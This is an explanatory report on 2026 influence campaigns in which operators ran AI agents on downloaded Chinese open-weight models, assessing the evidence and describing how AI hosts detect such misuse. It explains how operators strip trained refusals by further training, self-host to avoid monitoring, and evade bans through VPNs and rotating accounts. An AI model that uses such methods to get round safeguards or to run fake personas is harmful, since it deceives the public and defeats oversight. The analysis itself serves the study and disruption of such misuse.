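# Chinese open-weight models in the AI-agent influence campaigns of 2026

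## What did The New York Times report, and what is an open-weight model?

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation by Sheera Frenkel, Eli Tan and Dustin Volz into four social media campaigns that operators in Iran, China and Israel ran with AI agents. The campaigns were influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The operators built their agents on Chinese AI models that anyone can download.

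Such operations are much older than AI agents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in its August *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it has counted covert networks from 81 countries so far, aimed at audiences in at least 135. Daniel Adelson (2026) recalls in *Iran's "Bot Army"*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, that foreign campaigns used to need whole teams of "trolls" to write the posts and manage the accounts. Generative AI then took over parts of the job, first profile photos and later text and video. Meta found some use of generative AI in every covert network described in its August report.

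The Times reported that AI agents had taken over almost all the work of running an influence campaign. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), operators released hundreds of agents, which opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false information about politics and current events, and coordinated the messages. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, whose summary appears as The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), says slightly more cautiously that they handled "nearly the entire process". That wording is safer, since at least one of the four operators bought its accounts instead of having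 agents open them.

Officials called the campaigns crude and considered the method more significant than the results. Adelson reports that officials in Washington mainly feared the same technique would be used more widely before the November 2026 midterm elections. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Times that agent-led campaigns would probably become more common. He said agents increase the scale of a campaign and can also "blend in and look more like a human user".

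### The four campaigns

The Iranian campaign is the best documented of the four. Its operators addressed Americans while posing as ordinary residents of large US cities. They shared popular memes, criticised the Republican Party, and tagged politicians and reporters. According to The Express Tribune, the accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the operation to state-backed actors.

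Three weeks before the Times story, Meta announced that it had removed a network of 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that matches this description in almost every detail. The people behind the accounts claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and they connected only through proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada. About 79,400 Instagram accounts followed at least one of the 31, which is presumably the source of the figure of nearly 80,000. That figure counts accounts, so the number of people may be lower, and the number who read any given post is unknown.

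Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) adds that the operators also wrote to prominent political figures and news outlets to propose joint posts. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these approaches succeeded. Meta rated the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", though Axios notes that state-backed campaigns typically do worse. Meta wrote that AI had generated some of the content but did not mention agents or a Chinese model.

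Very little is public about the Chinese campaign. Investigators traced it to state-backed actors, and officials included it among the cases in which agents ran on Chinese models. Neither The Express Tribune nor Israelinfo's *China, Iran and Israel Build Autonomous Bot Armies* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Times story, identifies the campaign's audience, messages, number of accounts or the organisation that ran it. Meta's August report, which mainly covers the first half of 2026, describes no influence operation from China that could supply these details.

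The named operator of the third campaign is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders used to work for NSO Group, the Israeli maker of phone spyware. The Jerusalem Post reported that IntelEye used agents based on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 fake accounts that joined the political debate ahead of the Israeli election. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them over to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. He said the agents used them to comment on posts and raise engagement, without much success. He called the work defensive research and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns.

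Almost as little is known about the second Israeli firm as about the Chinese operators. Israelinfo reports that both Israeli operations came from private companies unconnected with the state, but neither it nor The Express Tribune names the second company, its client or its target. In the same period, Meta removed an influence-for-hire network from Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts aimed at eight countries, including France, Togo and the United States. Meta named no company either, so its report doesn't show that the network belonged to the second firm.

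The Times counted thousands of fake accounts across the four cases, which differ a good deal in size. The Iranian network had 35 accounts on Meta's platforms, if it is the one Meta removed, while IntelEye says it bought 10,000.

### What the operators downloaded

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to decline certain requests. Once training ends, the weights are a set of files. A comparatively short program runs the model. It loads the files, takes in some text, calculates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.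 Everything the model learned is in the weights, so anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the whole model.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The press and specialists often call such models "open-source". Kyle Chan, a researcher on China at the Brookings Institution, uses that term in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, while John Meyers (2026) writes of "open-weight" models in *Where the Weight Lies*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. "Open-weight" is more exact, because open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which a programmer can rebuild it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, and many developers who publish weights do not release the data. Someone who downloads only the weights cannot recreate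 the model from scratch or check what it learned from, but can run it and change its behaviour with further training, so these limits hardly matter to a person who wants to run fake accounts.

The alternative is a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude do. People can use it through an app or website, and customers' software can use it through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive the model's answers. Either way, the user normally has an account with the company, and every request passes through its servers, so the company can block the request or close the account.

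Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on hardware that the user owns or rents. Users can instead go through an inference provider, a company that runs models, often open-weight ones from other developers, and sells access to them through its own API. A customer can use an open-weight model this way, but the provider still handles every request.

DeepSeek publishes its models for download and also offers them through its own app and API, so the same weights can run on DeepSeek's computers or on someone else's. Saying that IntelEye used DeepSeek therefore identifies the model's developer but not whose computers it ran on.

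### How one fake account posts one comment

Suppose an operator runs a fake Instagram account for a graphic designer in Atlanta and wants it to comment on a senator's post about immigration. The example is invented, but Meta found similar personas in the Iranian network.

An ordinary program first logs in to the account, typically through a proxy server so that the connection seems to come from the United States. It opens the senator's post and copies the text. It then combines a description of the invented designer, an instruction about the opinion to express, and the senator's words into a prompt, which is the text it sends to the model.

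The model contributes only a sentence or two to this comment. The program pastes this text into the comment box, submits it and records that the job is done. The model has no account on Instagram or connection to it, and it has no record of earlier comments unless the program includes them in the prompt.

So far, the program has determined every step and the model has only supplied words. In an agent, the model also chooses the steps. The program sends it the prompt and a list of tools for actions such as opening a page, searching, following an account, posting a comment or waiting an hour. The model outputs the name of the tool to use next. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model, repeating this loop until the task is finished or the program stops it. The operator can set a general goal, such as having the designer look like a regular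 user and bring up immigration twice a week, instead of scripting each action. With other tools and more steps, the same loop can open a new account or match the messages of fifty accounts.

Meta's August report describes a real system that did the narrower job. The Israeli for-hire network had connected its software to the API of an AI platform, which Meta did not name, and used it to mass-produce comments that suited the posts they appeared under. Clusters of automated accounts left these comments on the network's main accounts to widen those accounts' reach, a tactic the operators called "Mother-Child". Because each prompt went to the platform's API, the platform had at least a chance to notice thousands of requests for comments in the voices of invented people. With a self-hosted model, the prompt goes to a machine the operator controls and no AI company receives it, although the finished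 comment appears on Instagram in both cases.

### Safeguards, and who can switch them off

Safeguards are the refusals a developer trains into a model and the filters and monitoring a company places around it. Meta describes its own safeguards as layers, and although its account deals mainly with cyberattacks, the structure is much the same for other kinds of misuse. First, Meta trains the model to decline certain requests. Second, separate programs called classifiers check what users send and what the model returns, and can block or flag either. They work independently of the model's training, so a user who gets around the model's refusals still has to get past the classifiers. After release, Meta also watches for patterns of use that suggest misuse and acts against the people responsible.

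Only the first of these layers comes with a downloaded model. Refusals result from training, so they are part of the weights. The classifiers and the monitoring are separate systems on the company's servers. Developers can publish classifiers too, as Meta has done with Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, but the person running the model decides whether to install them. Anyone who has the weights can also weaken or remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

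US officials told the Times that the operators had switched off the safeguards in most of the cases. Summaries of the story differ on what this involved. Adelson writes that the operators removed built-in mechanisms meant to prevent the creation of fake profiles. Israelinfo writes that the models had no barriers against opening fake accounts or posing as real people in discussions, but also that open models let developers disable such protection. The Jerusalem Post writes that the operators altered the models so that the agents could evade safeguards designed to verify users, which sounds more like a social network's sign-up checks. Retraining a model to drop its refusals takes some skill and effort, while running a model that never refused such requests takes none. Getting past Instagram's sign-up checks is a separate problem that changing the model does not by itself solve. The officials'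 statement is compatible with any mixture of these, though it implies that the operators left the safeguards in place in some cases.

An operator who has been found is easier to stop if the model is hosted rather than downloaded. OpenAI or Anthropic can close the account of a customer who uses a hosted model to run fake profiles, and the customer's agents then stop working until the operator finds another account or model. Chan told the Times that no company can shut down a model that runs on private hardware. If DeepSeek withdrew a model from its website, existing copies would still work. Peter Hall's Scientific American article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* links the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models to the same weakness in safeguards that depend on the developer's control. Chan's point doesn't extend to rented servers, because the company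 that owns them can end the rental if it learns what the machines are doing.

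## How strong is the evidence that Chinese open-weight models ran the campaigns?

The claim that Chinese open-weight models ran the four campaigns comes mainly from US officials whom The New York Times did not name. Neither they nor the social networks have published technical evidence identifying the model behind any campaign. IntelEye's co-founder confirmed that the company worked with DeepSeek, but the other three cases have no named source. The claim is plausible for those three, but outsiders cannot check it.

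### Who vouches for what

The Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) states, without citing a source, that the operators turned to Chinese "open-source" models and built agents from them. Two paragraphs later, it attributes to US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly the claims that agents on Chinese models handled every stage and that operators switched off safeguards in most cases.

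The article's security researchers, who are also unnamed, confirm less than the officials do. In the text republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), they and the officials describe how agents opened networks of fake accounts, and both groups express concern about the Iranian campaign. Among sources with knowledge of the campaigns, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* attributes statements about Chinese models only to the officials. The named experts, Kyle Chan and Kyle Crichton, comment on what open models and agents make possible in general.

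The article also cites reports by TikTok and Meta, which say that people use AI to create accounts and content on the two platforms. Meta's August report doesn't name the model behind any of the influence operations it describes. That leaves IntelEye's Maor Sellek as the only named person with first-hand knowledge of a campaign, and he has an obvious interest in making his company's work look good.

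Anonymous sourcing is normal for a story about intelligence findings and doesn't suggest that the officials are wrong. But an Instagram comment doesn't show which model wrote it. To identify the model with confidence, an investigator would usually need access to the operator's machines or messages, records from a company that ran the model, or an admission. Intelligence agencies sometimes have such access but can rarely say so. Readers therefore can't tell whether unnamed officials are relying on, for example, DeepSeek's files found on an Iranian server or a guess based on the style of some posts. The files would justify much more confidence than the guess.

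Evidence that the operators used a Chinese open-weight model wouldn't show that they hosted it themselves. Chan's point about private hardware, which Adelson also makes, applies to all open-weight models and doesn't establish where these ones ran. The best evidence for self-hosting is indirect. If the operators switched off safeguards by changing the model, they probably had their own copy, because API customers usually can't alter the weights. But operators can also get round a hosted model's refusals with careful prompting, and a summary might describe that as switching off safeguards too.

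### DeepSeek and the other three campaigns

DeepSeek is the only model that the coverage names, and the careful accounts name it only for IntelEye. The Jerusalem Post and the Israeli news site Walla both limit it this way. The Express Tribune refers to "freely available Chinese AI models" without naming one. The Times's own passages on the Iranian and Chinese campaigns don't name a model either.

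*DeepSeek's AI Agents* (2026), a Hebrew article by Gali Fialkov for the Israeli trade site People and Computers, reports that Iran, China and the Israeli companies had all moved to agents built on DeepSeek. The Times did not report that, and the claim is much more specific than the accusation the officials made. Several Chinese developers publish capable models, and the Times links the words "Chinese 'open-source' A.I. models" to a June article about a different developer, Z.ai. An Iranian operator could have picked any of these models, or several. So the case can't tell us much yet about how DeepSeek's safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

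Retellings also made the campaigns sound more autonomous. The Times wrote of "minimal human interaction", although its headline called the campaigns autonomous. Adelson calls them completely autonomous and says they no longer need a human operator, but adds in the same paragraph that the agents work almost without human contact. Only the milder wording is sourced, and it means people could still be choosing the targets, writing the personas, buying the accounts and restarting the software when it breaks.

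### Two versions of what IntelEye did

Sellek and the officials both say that IntelEye's agents ran fake accounts and commented on other people's posts. Sellek also confirmed that the company used DeepSeek. His confirmation is the best evidence in the affair about which model was used, because he had little to gain from inventing it.

Naming DeepSeek does fit his explanation, though. He told the Times that the work was meant to show how "models with insufficient safeguards could be misused" and to improve detection. If DeepSeek's model had insufficient safeguards, IntelEye may have had few or none to turn off. Its work could then be an exception to the officials' statement that operators had turned off safeguards in "most" cases.

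A US security official briefed on the campaign told the Times that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. But Sellek says the company bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked.

If the official is right, the agents passed the sign-up checks of four large social networks thousands of times, and IntelEye's campaign is a real example of agents handling every stage. According to Sellek, someone else had already opened the accounts, so the agents only had to log in and comment, a much easier job that ordinary automation has done for years.

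Sellek's claim about the purchase is believable because there is a large market in ready-made accounts. Meta's report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use. It also describes a network run from France and Spain that appears to have bought some of its profiles from account farms, which open fake accounts in bulk and sell them. An investigator who saw thousands of new profiles controlled by agents might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agents had opened them.

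The difference in numbers is easier to explain, because "thousands" could include accounts that IntelEye bought and never got working, or that the networks closed soon after the agents took over. Sellek's figures mean that nine out of ten purchased accounts failed. Either the networks' defences caught most of them or the seller delivered many accounts that didn't work. Only in the first case would the failures be some evidence of how well the networks detect agents.

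IntelEye's purpose is harder to judge from the outside. The accounts posted both for and against Netanyahu, which would fit a neutral experiment, but also a campaign to inflame an argument or a company building believable accounts for future clients. Even if the accounts were for research, they would break Meta's rules, because Meta removes networks that mislead people with false identities, whatever they post. Israelis reading the comments before an election would have had no way of knowing they were part of a test. Still, if an influence operation is an effort to sway opinion, whether IntelEye's work was one depends on its purpose.

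IntelEye's business fits either story, because a company that sells online intelligence could use research on spotting bots and would also have the skills to run bots for a customer. The Intercept (2024) described IntelEye, which officially launched in June 2023, as a firm that claims to search the dark web, which ordinary browsers and search engines don't reach. According to the same article, Sellek's co-founder, Haba, had reportedly told the newspaper Israel Hayom that Shalev Hulio, the former head of NSO Group, was an investor in IntelEye, while Sellek said that Hulio held no shares. Both statements could be true if Hulio put in money some other way, but documents would be better evidence than a co-founder's word.

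The social networks could settle the first question fairly easily, because they know when each account was opened and from which IP address and device. If the accounts had existed for months before IntelEye's software first logged in to them, that would support the claim that they were bought. An invoice from the seller would too. If batches of accounts were opened on the same machines that later posted the comments, that would support the official's version.

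A research plan written before the test would support Sellek's account of its purpose, as would evidence that IntelEye told the social media companies in advance. There seems to have been no such warning, since the official said the activity came to the attention of those companies and US intelligence earlier in the year. A detection tool or a published result would also support his account, although a company can write up a result after a newspaper calls. A contract with a political client would be strong evidence against it.

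### The Iranian network that Meta removed

The Iranian campaign has a second source, because the network that Meta disclosed on 27 August 2026 is very probably the one in the Times. The follower count is the most striking match, but it would prove little alone, because another Iranian network in Meta's report, aimed at Azerbaijan, had about 77,200 followers on Instagram, nearly as many as the 79,400 of this one. The identification is strong because the audience, personas, tagging and politics also match, and Meta's report describes only one Iranian network aimed at the United States. It is still an inference, because the Times doesn't link Meta's Iranian case to its own, although it cites Meta's report for its general findings about AI and says the company identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns "without providing details".

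If the two networks are the same, Meta confirms that the network existed and that its operators were in Iran. It doesn't confirm that a state backed them, since it reports only links to "actors in Iran". It also doesn't confirm that they used agents or Chinese models. The only use of AI it reports is some generated content, which Axios says included memes.

Meta doesn't mention agents or other automation in its summary of the Iranian network. This counts a little against the officials' account, because Meta does mention automation elsewhere in the report. It describes automated accounts in the Israeli network, and in a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria it noticed different accounts posting identical messages in very short succession, a sign that a script was posting them. On its own, the Iranian summary suggests a few people using an image generator. But the summary is only two paragraphs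 long, Meta may have held details back, and an agent that posts at human speed may look much like a person.

The officials and Meta may not be independent sources. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the company had shared information about the operation with US law enforcement, so the officials' description of the personas and the followers may have come from Meta. If so, the close match between the two accounts shows that they concern the same network, but it is no reason to trust the officials more on the points that Meta left out.

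The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Meta removed 35 accounts, while the Times described hundreds of agents opening networks of accounts. One agent can run several accounts, so it would be strange to use hundreds of agents for 35. The operators might have had many more accounts on X or TikTok. Meta mentions other platforms in most of its case studies but not in this one, though it may not have looked for accounts elsewhere or may not have reported them.

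A simpler reading is that "hundreds" is the total for all four campaigns. The sentence in the Times refers to the countries and groups together, and most of the agents could be IntelEye's, since it had 1,000 working accounts. The Iranian operation would then be small enough for a few people to run by hand. Agents may still have run it, but the size of the network isn't evidence that they did.

There is even less to check about the Chinese campaign, because Meta's report contains no case that could match it. For now, the only public evidence that agents on a Chinese model ran it is the officials' claim. A Chinese model is probably the obvious choice for a Chinese state operation, but that general expectation adds no evidence about this campaign.

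### Is Meta's Israeli network the second Israeli campaign?

The Israeli influence-for-hire network in Meta's report produced its comments through "one AI-platform's API", so it was not hosting the model itself. If the network belonged to the second Israeli company in the Times story, that company's campaign would be the only one of the four for which a platform has disclosed how the operators accessed their model.

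The network in Meta's report was almost certainly not IntelEye's. It had 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts, close to the roughly 1,000 that IntelEye says it had working, but they addressed people in France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States. Over the summer, IntelEye's accounts joined the debate ahead of the Israeli election. Meta's report mainly covers the first half of the year and doesn't list Israel among the network's targets.

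A better candidate is BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations. In a May story carried by ThePrint, Reuters reported on documents that described a 14-week operation in Africa. Meta told Reuters that the network behind the operation was tied to a disinformation campaign before the French municipal elections in March. It said the network originated in Israel and mainly targeted France, but didn't say who was responsible.

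In June, Stargardter (2026) reported for Reuters that Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of Viginum, had named BlackCore after a technical investigation. Viginum is the French government agency that watches for foreign interference in public debate. Brillant said the same method had apparently been used in Angola, Togo and Scotland and in New York's 2025 municipal election. Meta lists France, Angola, Togo and the United Kingdom among the network's targets, and reports that a small cluster of its bots was aimed at the New York mayoral campaign.

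The French investigation also found signs of automation. VIGINUM, which called the operation Rokh Solis, traced an infrastructure with a wide range of tools for artificially amplifying posts. This fits the clusters of commenting accounts in Meta's report. Two Israeli operators are unlikely to have independently chosen such similar places and methods, so Meta's network was probably BlackCore's, although Meta has not said so.

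The link from BlackCore to the Times story is much weaker. The second company is known to share only a country, a line of business and some use of AI with BlackCore, and more than one Israeli company fits that description. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026), by Alberto Fittarelli, John Scott-Railton and Maia Scott, shows that BlackCore also trained government employees in Angola and launched a supervised influence operation with them.

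The note came out on 17 September, the day before the Times story. BlackCore's name had been in the press since May, so if the Times had meant BlackCore, at least one of the summaries would probably have mentioned it. The Express Tribune and Israelinfo don't, which is mild evidence that the Times meant a different company. Alternatively, the Times's sources may not have been willing to identify the firm, and the newspaper may not have been able to confirm its identity independently.

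Suppose all the same that Meta's network and the second Israeli campaign are one. There are then three possibilities for the API, and they have different consequences for the story:

- The platform may have sold access to a closed model, such as one from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Times would then be wrong that this campaign used a Chinese open-weight model, or the operators used more than one.
- It may have been a Chinese developer's own service, such as DeepSeek's. The model would be Chinese and open-weight, but its developer would have received every prompt.
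- It may have been an inference provider with a Chinese open-weight model on offer. The officials would be right about the model, and a company outside China might have handled the requests.

In all three cases, the operator reached the model through a company that could have cut off access, so Chan's point about private hardware would not apply to this campaign. The operators also could not have changed the weights themselves unless the platform offered that as a service. The officials said only that the safeguards were off in most of the cases, so one campaign may have left them on.

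If Meta's network is unrelated, we can't learn anything about the four campaigns from the API. Meta has not yet named the AI platform or said whether the model was Chinese, and doing either would remove most of the uncertainty.

### Had agents already reached a large scale?

Three weeks before the Times story, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI "extensively at scale". It added that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still stood in the way of fully automating such operations.

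Meta's finding is compatible with the newspaper's report of hundreds of agents, because four crude campaigns do not amount to extensive use. Meta also mainly sees activity on its own services, and most of IntelEye's activity may have come too late for a report on the first half of the year. Two Six Technologies, a US security contractor, similarly found that Russian and Chinese influence operators on X were not widely using agents to create accounts. That could be true even if a few operators had already started doing so.

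The claim that agents handled every stage is harder to reconcile with Meta's report. If the Iranian network is the one Meta removed, it ran on Instagram during the months the report covers, and Meta's investigators examined it. An operation run entirely by agents would have been the clearest example available for Meta's discussion of AI in influence operations, but Meta chose the Israeli commenting network instead. Perhaps the officials got their evidence about the Iranian agents from elsewhere and Meta never had it, or perhaps the agents did less than the officials believe.

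The Times quotes Meta in support of its story, but Meta's full sentence gives weaker support. According to the newspaper, Meta said AI was now part of automated systems that can produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". Meta's next words are "per unit of output", so the claim is about how little work each comment takes. A person might still spend all day running a system that produces ten thousand comments. Meta also presents the claim as something that recent developments "suggest", and its example is the Israeli network that used an API. The quotation therefore confirms that operators are automating their work, but not that they are using agents or Chinese models to do it.

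A network that calls a model to write comments and a network that lets a model choose its own steps can look the same on Instagram. This is probably the main reason the platforms' evidence can't settle how autonomous the campaigns were. The operators' software or the model's logs would show this, but IntelEye is the only operator that has publicly discussed either.

### What is known about each campaign

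The last row of the table is a network that Meta removed, which may or may not have belonged to the second Israeli company.

| Campaign | Model | How the operators accessed it | Degree of autonomy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Chinese open-weight model, name not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agents handled every stage, according to officials; Meta mentions only some AI-generated content | Unnamed US officials and researchers in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*; Meta, if it is the same network |
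| China | Chinese open-weight model, name not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agents handled every stage, according to officials | Unnamed US officials in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* |
| IntelEye | DeepSeek, version not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agents commented from the accounts; whether they also opened them is disputed | Sellek, in The Jerusalem Post; a US security official in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* |
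| Second Israeli company | Chinese open-weight model, name not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agents handled every stage, according to officials | Unnamed US officials in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* |
| Israeli network removed by Meta | Not disclosed | API of one AI platform, name not disclosed | Automated accounts posted AI-written comments; use of agents not disclosed | Meta |

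## How do AI companies catch influence operations on the models they host?

Customers' requests pass through OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers, so the companies can see instructions that an influence operator would never post in public. They search these requests for misuse, close the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases. This monitoring can produce the kind of evidence that is missing for most of the campaigns in the Times story.

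The main recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Their operators ranged from government officials to one person in rural Bangladesh with a home-made program.

### From customer records to a closed account

Like any online business, a company that hosts a model has the email address or phone number each customer registered with, and billing details if the customer pays. It also sees the IP address of each connection, which gives a rough location unless the customer uses a VPN, a service that relays the connection through a computer elsewhere. Anthropic mentions phone numbers, masked IP addresses and "account telemetry" (technical data about an account's activity). It doesn't mention payment records in any of the nine cases, so it is unclear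 how much those help.

The conversations usually contain much more information. They include the prompts, the model's answers and any files the customer uploads, even if the customer has built a private system on top of the model. For example, an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Because the platform used Claude, Anthropic could read a file in the system's setup that described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.

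Popular services have too many conversations for people to read, so software first selects which ones to examine. Anthropic says that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material produce signals its systems are trained to detect, but it doesn't publish a list of them. The finished text is often a poor signal. A Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Plenty of people might write such a tweet. The deception was in the operator's instruction to make the batch look like spontaneous comments from the public, and X never receives that instruction.

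Even a good classifier will flag many innocent people, because influence operators are rare. Suppose a hypothetical host has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to influence operations. Its classifier flags 90 of those 100, but also one in every thousand innocent accounts, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged accounts then belongs to an influence operation. Meta describes a version of this problem for the classifiers that look for cyberattacks on its own models, which have to catch malicious requests without blocking legitimate security research.

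Human investigators have to determine whether flagged activity is part of an influence operation. OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on patterns in an actor's behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of accounts that showed such patterns. Users in both groups wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. One group asked for comments written as if by ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills, and uploaded a report on its own strategy for influencing public opinion. A user in the other group called the accounts it ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded that the first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with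 provincial government clients, but it couldn't establish which institution the second belonged to.

The investigators also search the public internet for text the model wrote. An exact match connects the customer's account to a social media account and shows that somebody used the text. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output word for word. Anthropic also traced about 70 fake local news sites to a single Claude account, partly because they all ran on shared infrastructure behind one deployment, and attributed them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

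Once Anthropic has identified an operation, it bans the accounts and tries to name the organisation behind them. It then shares indicators, such as web domains, social media handles and hosting identifiers, with other companies, research partners and, where it considers this appropriate, the authorities. Other companies can search their own records for these indicators, so X can look up a handle even though it can't look up a prompt typed into Claude. Meta publishes many of its own indicators on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where independent researchers can also use them.

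### Three Iranian institutions on Claude

In the most detailed of its state-linked cases, Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked within or on behalf of Iranian propaganda institutions. One institution was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry. Another was the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. Anthropic doesn't connect any of them to the Iranian campaign that the Times reported.

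Much of the users' work on Claude was planning. They had it write doctrine manuals, systems of invented personas, timing schemes for spreading posts, and databases of targets that named international officials and Iranian opposition figures. One set of documents laid out a nine-part programme of influence abroad, and another covered the organisation of the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office.

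The users also had Claude turn government intelligence bulletins into content in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to expand to 20 languages. They wanted it to look like the work of foreign writers or independent news sources. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings. The Bina user wrote messages in the official voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

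Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. They repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation, and some of their documents had their institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic checked these details against public sources, which confirmed the roles of the people involved.

The users are unlikely to have lied to the chatbot about where they worked, because someone posing as an Iranian official would have had little reason to plan a state funeral in detail, and the public sources agreed with what the users said. But Anthropic hasn't published the conversations. Outsiders can check that the institutions exist and that the posts appeared, but they mostly have to rely on the company's reading of its own records for the connection between them.

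Some of the operation was visible without those records. Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards distributed its material on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform, and an account on Threads attacked a news outlet. Readers would have seen partisan posts by somebody unknown. Anthropic had the intelligence bulletin the user started from, the instruction to disguise its origin, and the text Claude produced. Together, these show that a state institution was posing as an independent source.

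The manuals and target databases were working papers, and the plan for 20 languages had mostly not been carried out, so no social network could have found these by examining posts. Only the host could have learned of them without a leak, a hacked computer or an informant.

This is also why a host can sometimes act before an operation has an audience. In the Iranian case, some of the material was already public, and Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far influence operations spread. The scale runs from One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Six. Category Three here meant that the content had appeared on several platforms. Anthropic can't see who reads a post outside Claude, so it relied on public sources and other companies for information about the audience.

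### How long does a ban last?

The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. According to Anthropic, the operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request Bengali-language material from Claude in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The stories promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, to rural viewers with limited literacy. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them on YouTube. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account if spread evenly.

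If Anthropic had found and closed only one of the operator's 29 accounts, the operator could have kept using the other 28. Anthropic doesn't say that the operator opened new accounts after losing old ones, so this isn't quite a case of a banned user coming back. The company says it banned the accounts associated with the operation and expects the person to try again, so it also built detections around the operation's habits. A request for the same unusual batch of headlines, stories and image descriptions stands out whichever phone number the customer registered with.

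An Iranian operation that Microsoft named Storm-2035 came back after being banned. OpenAI first banned it in August 2024, a week after Microsoft published information about it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write articles for five fake news sites and comments for social media, some about the US presidential election. OpenAI shared what it knew with government, election campaigns and other companies. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), Meta then confirmed that the operation's one known Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network Meta had disrupted in December 2022.

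Less than ten months after the first ban, OpenAI reported that it had banned the operators again. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a narrower effort that wrote comments only for X, where a typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes. The first ban may have made the operators more cautious, since they now seemed to keep different parts of their work separate. It probably didn't reduce their influence much, because most of their posts in 2024 had also received few or no likes. Meta reaches a similar conclusion about several kinds of threat, writing that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", although it makes them more expensive to run.

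A model's refusal can have the same limited effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI obtained this evidence about self-hosted models only because someone in the organisation still used ChatGPT to edit reports.

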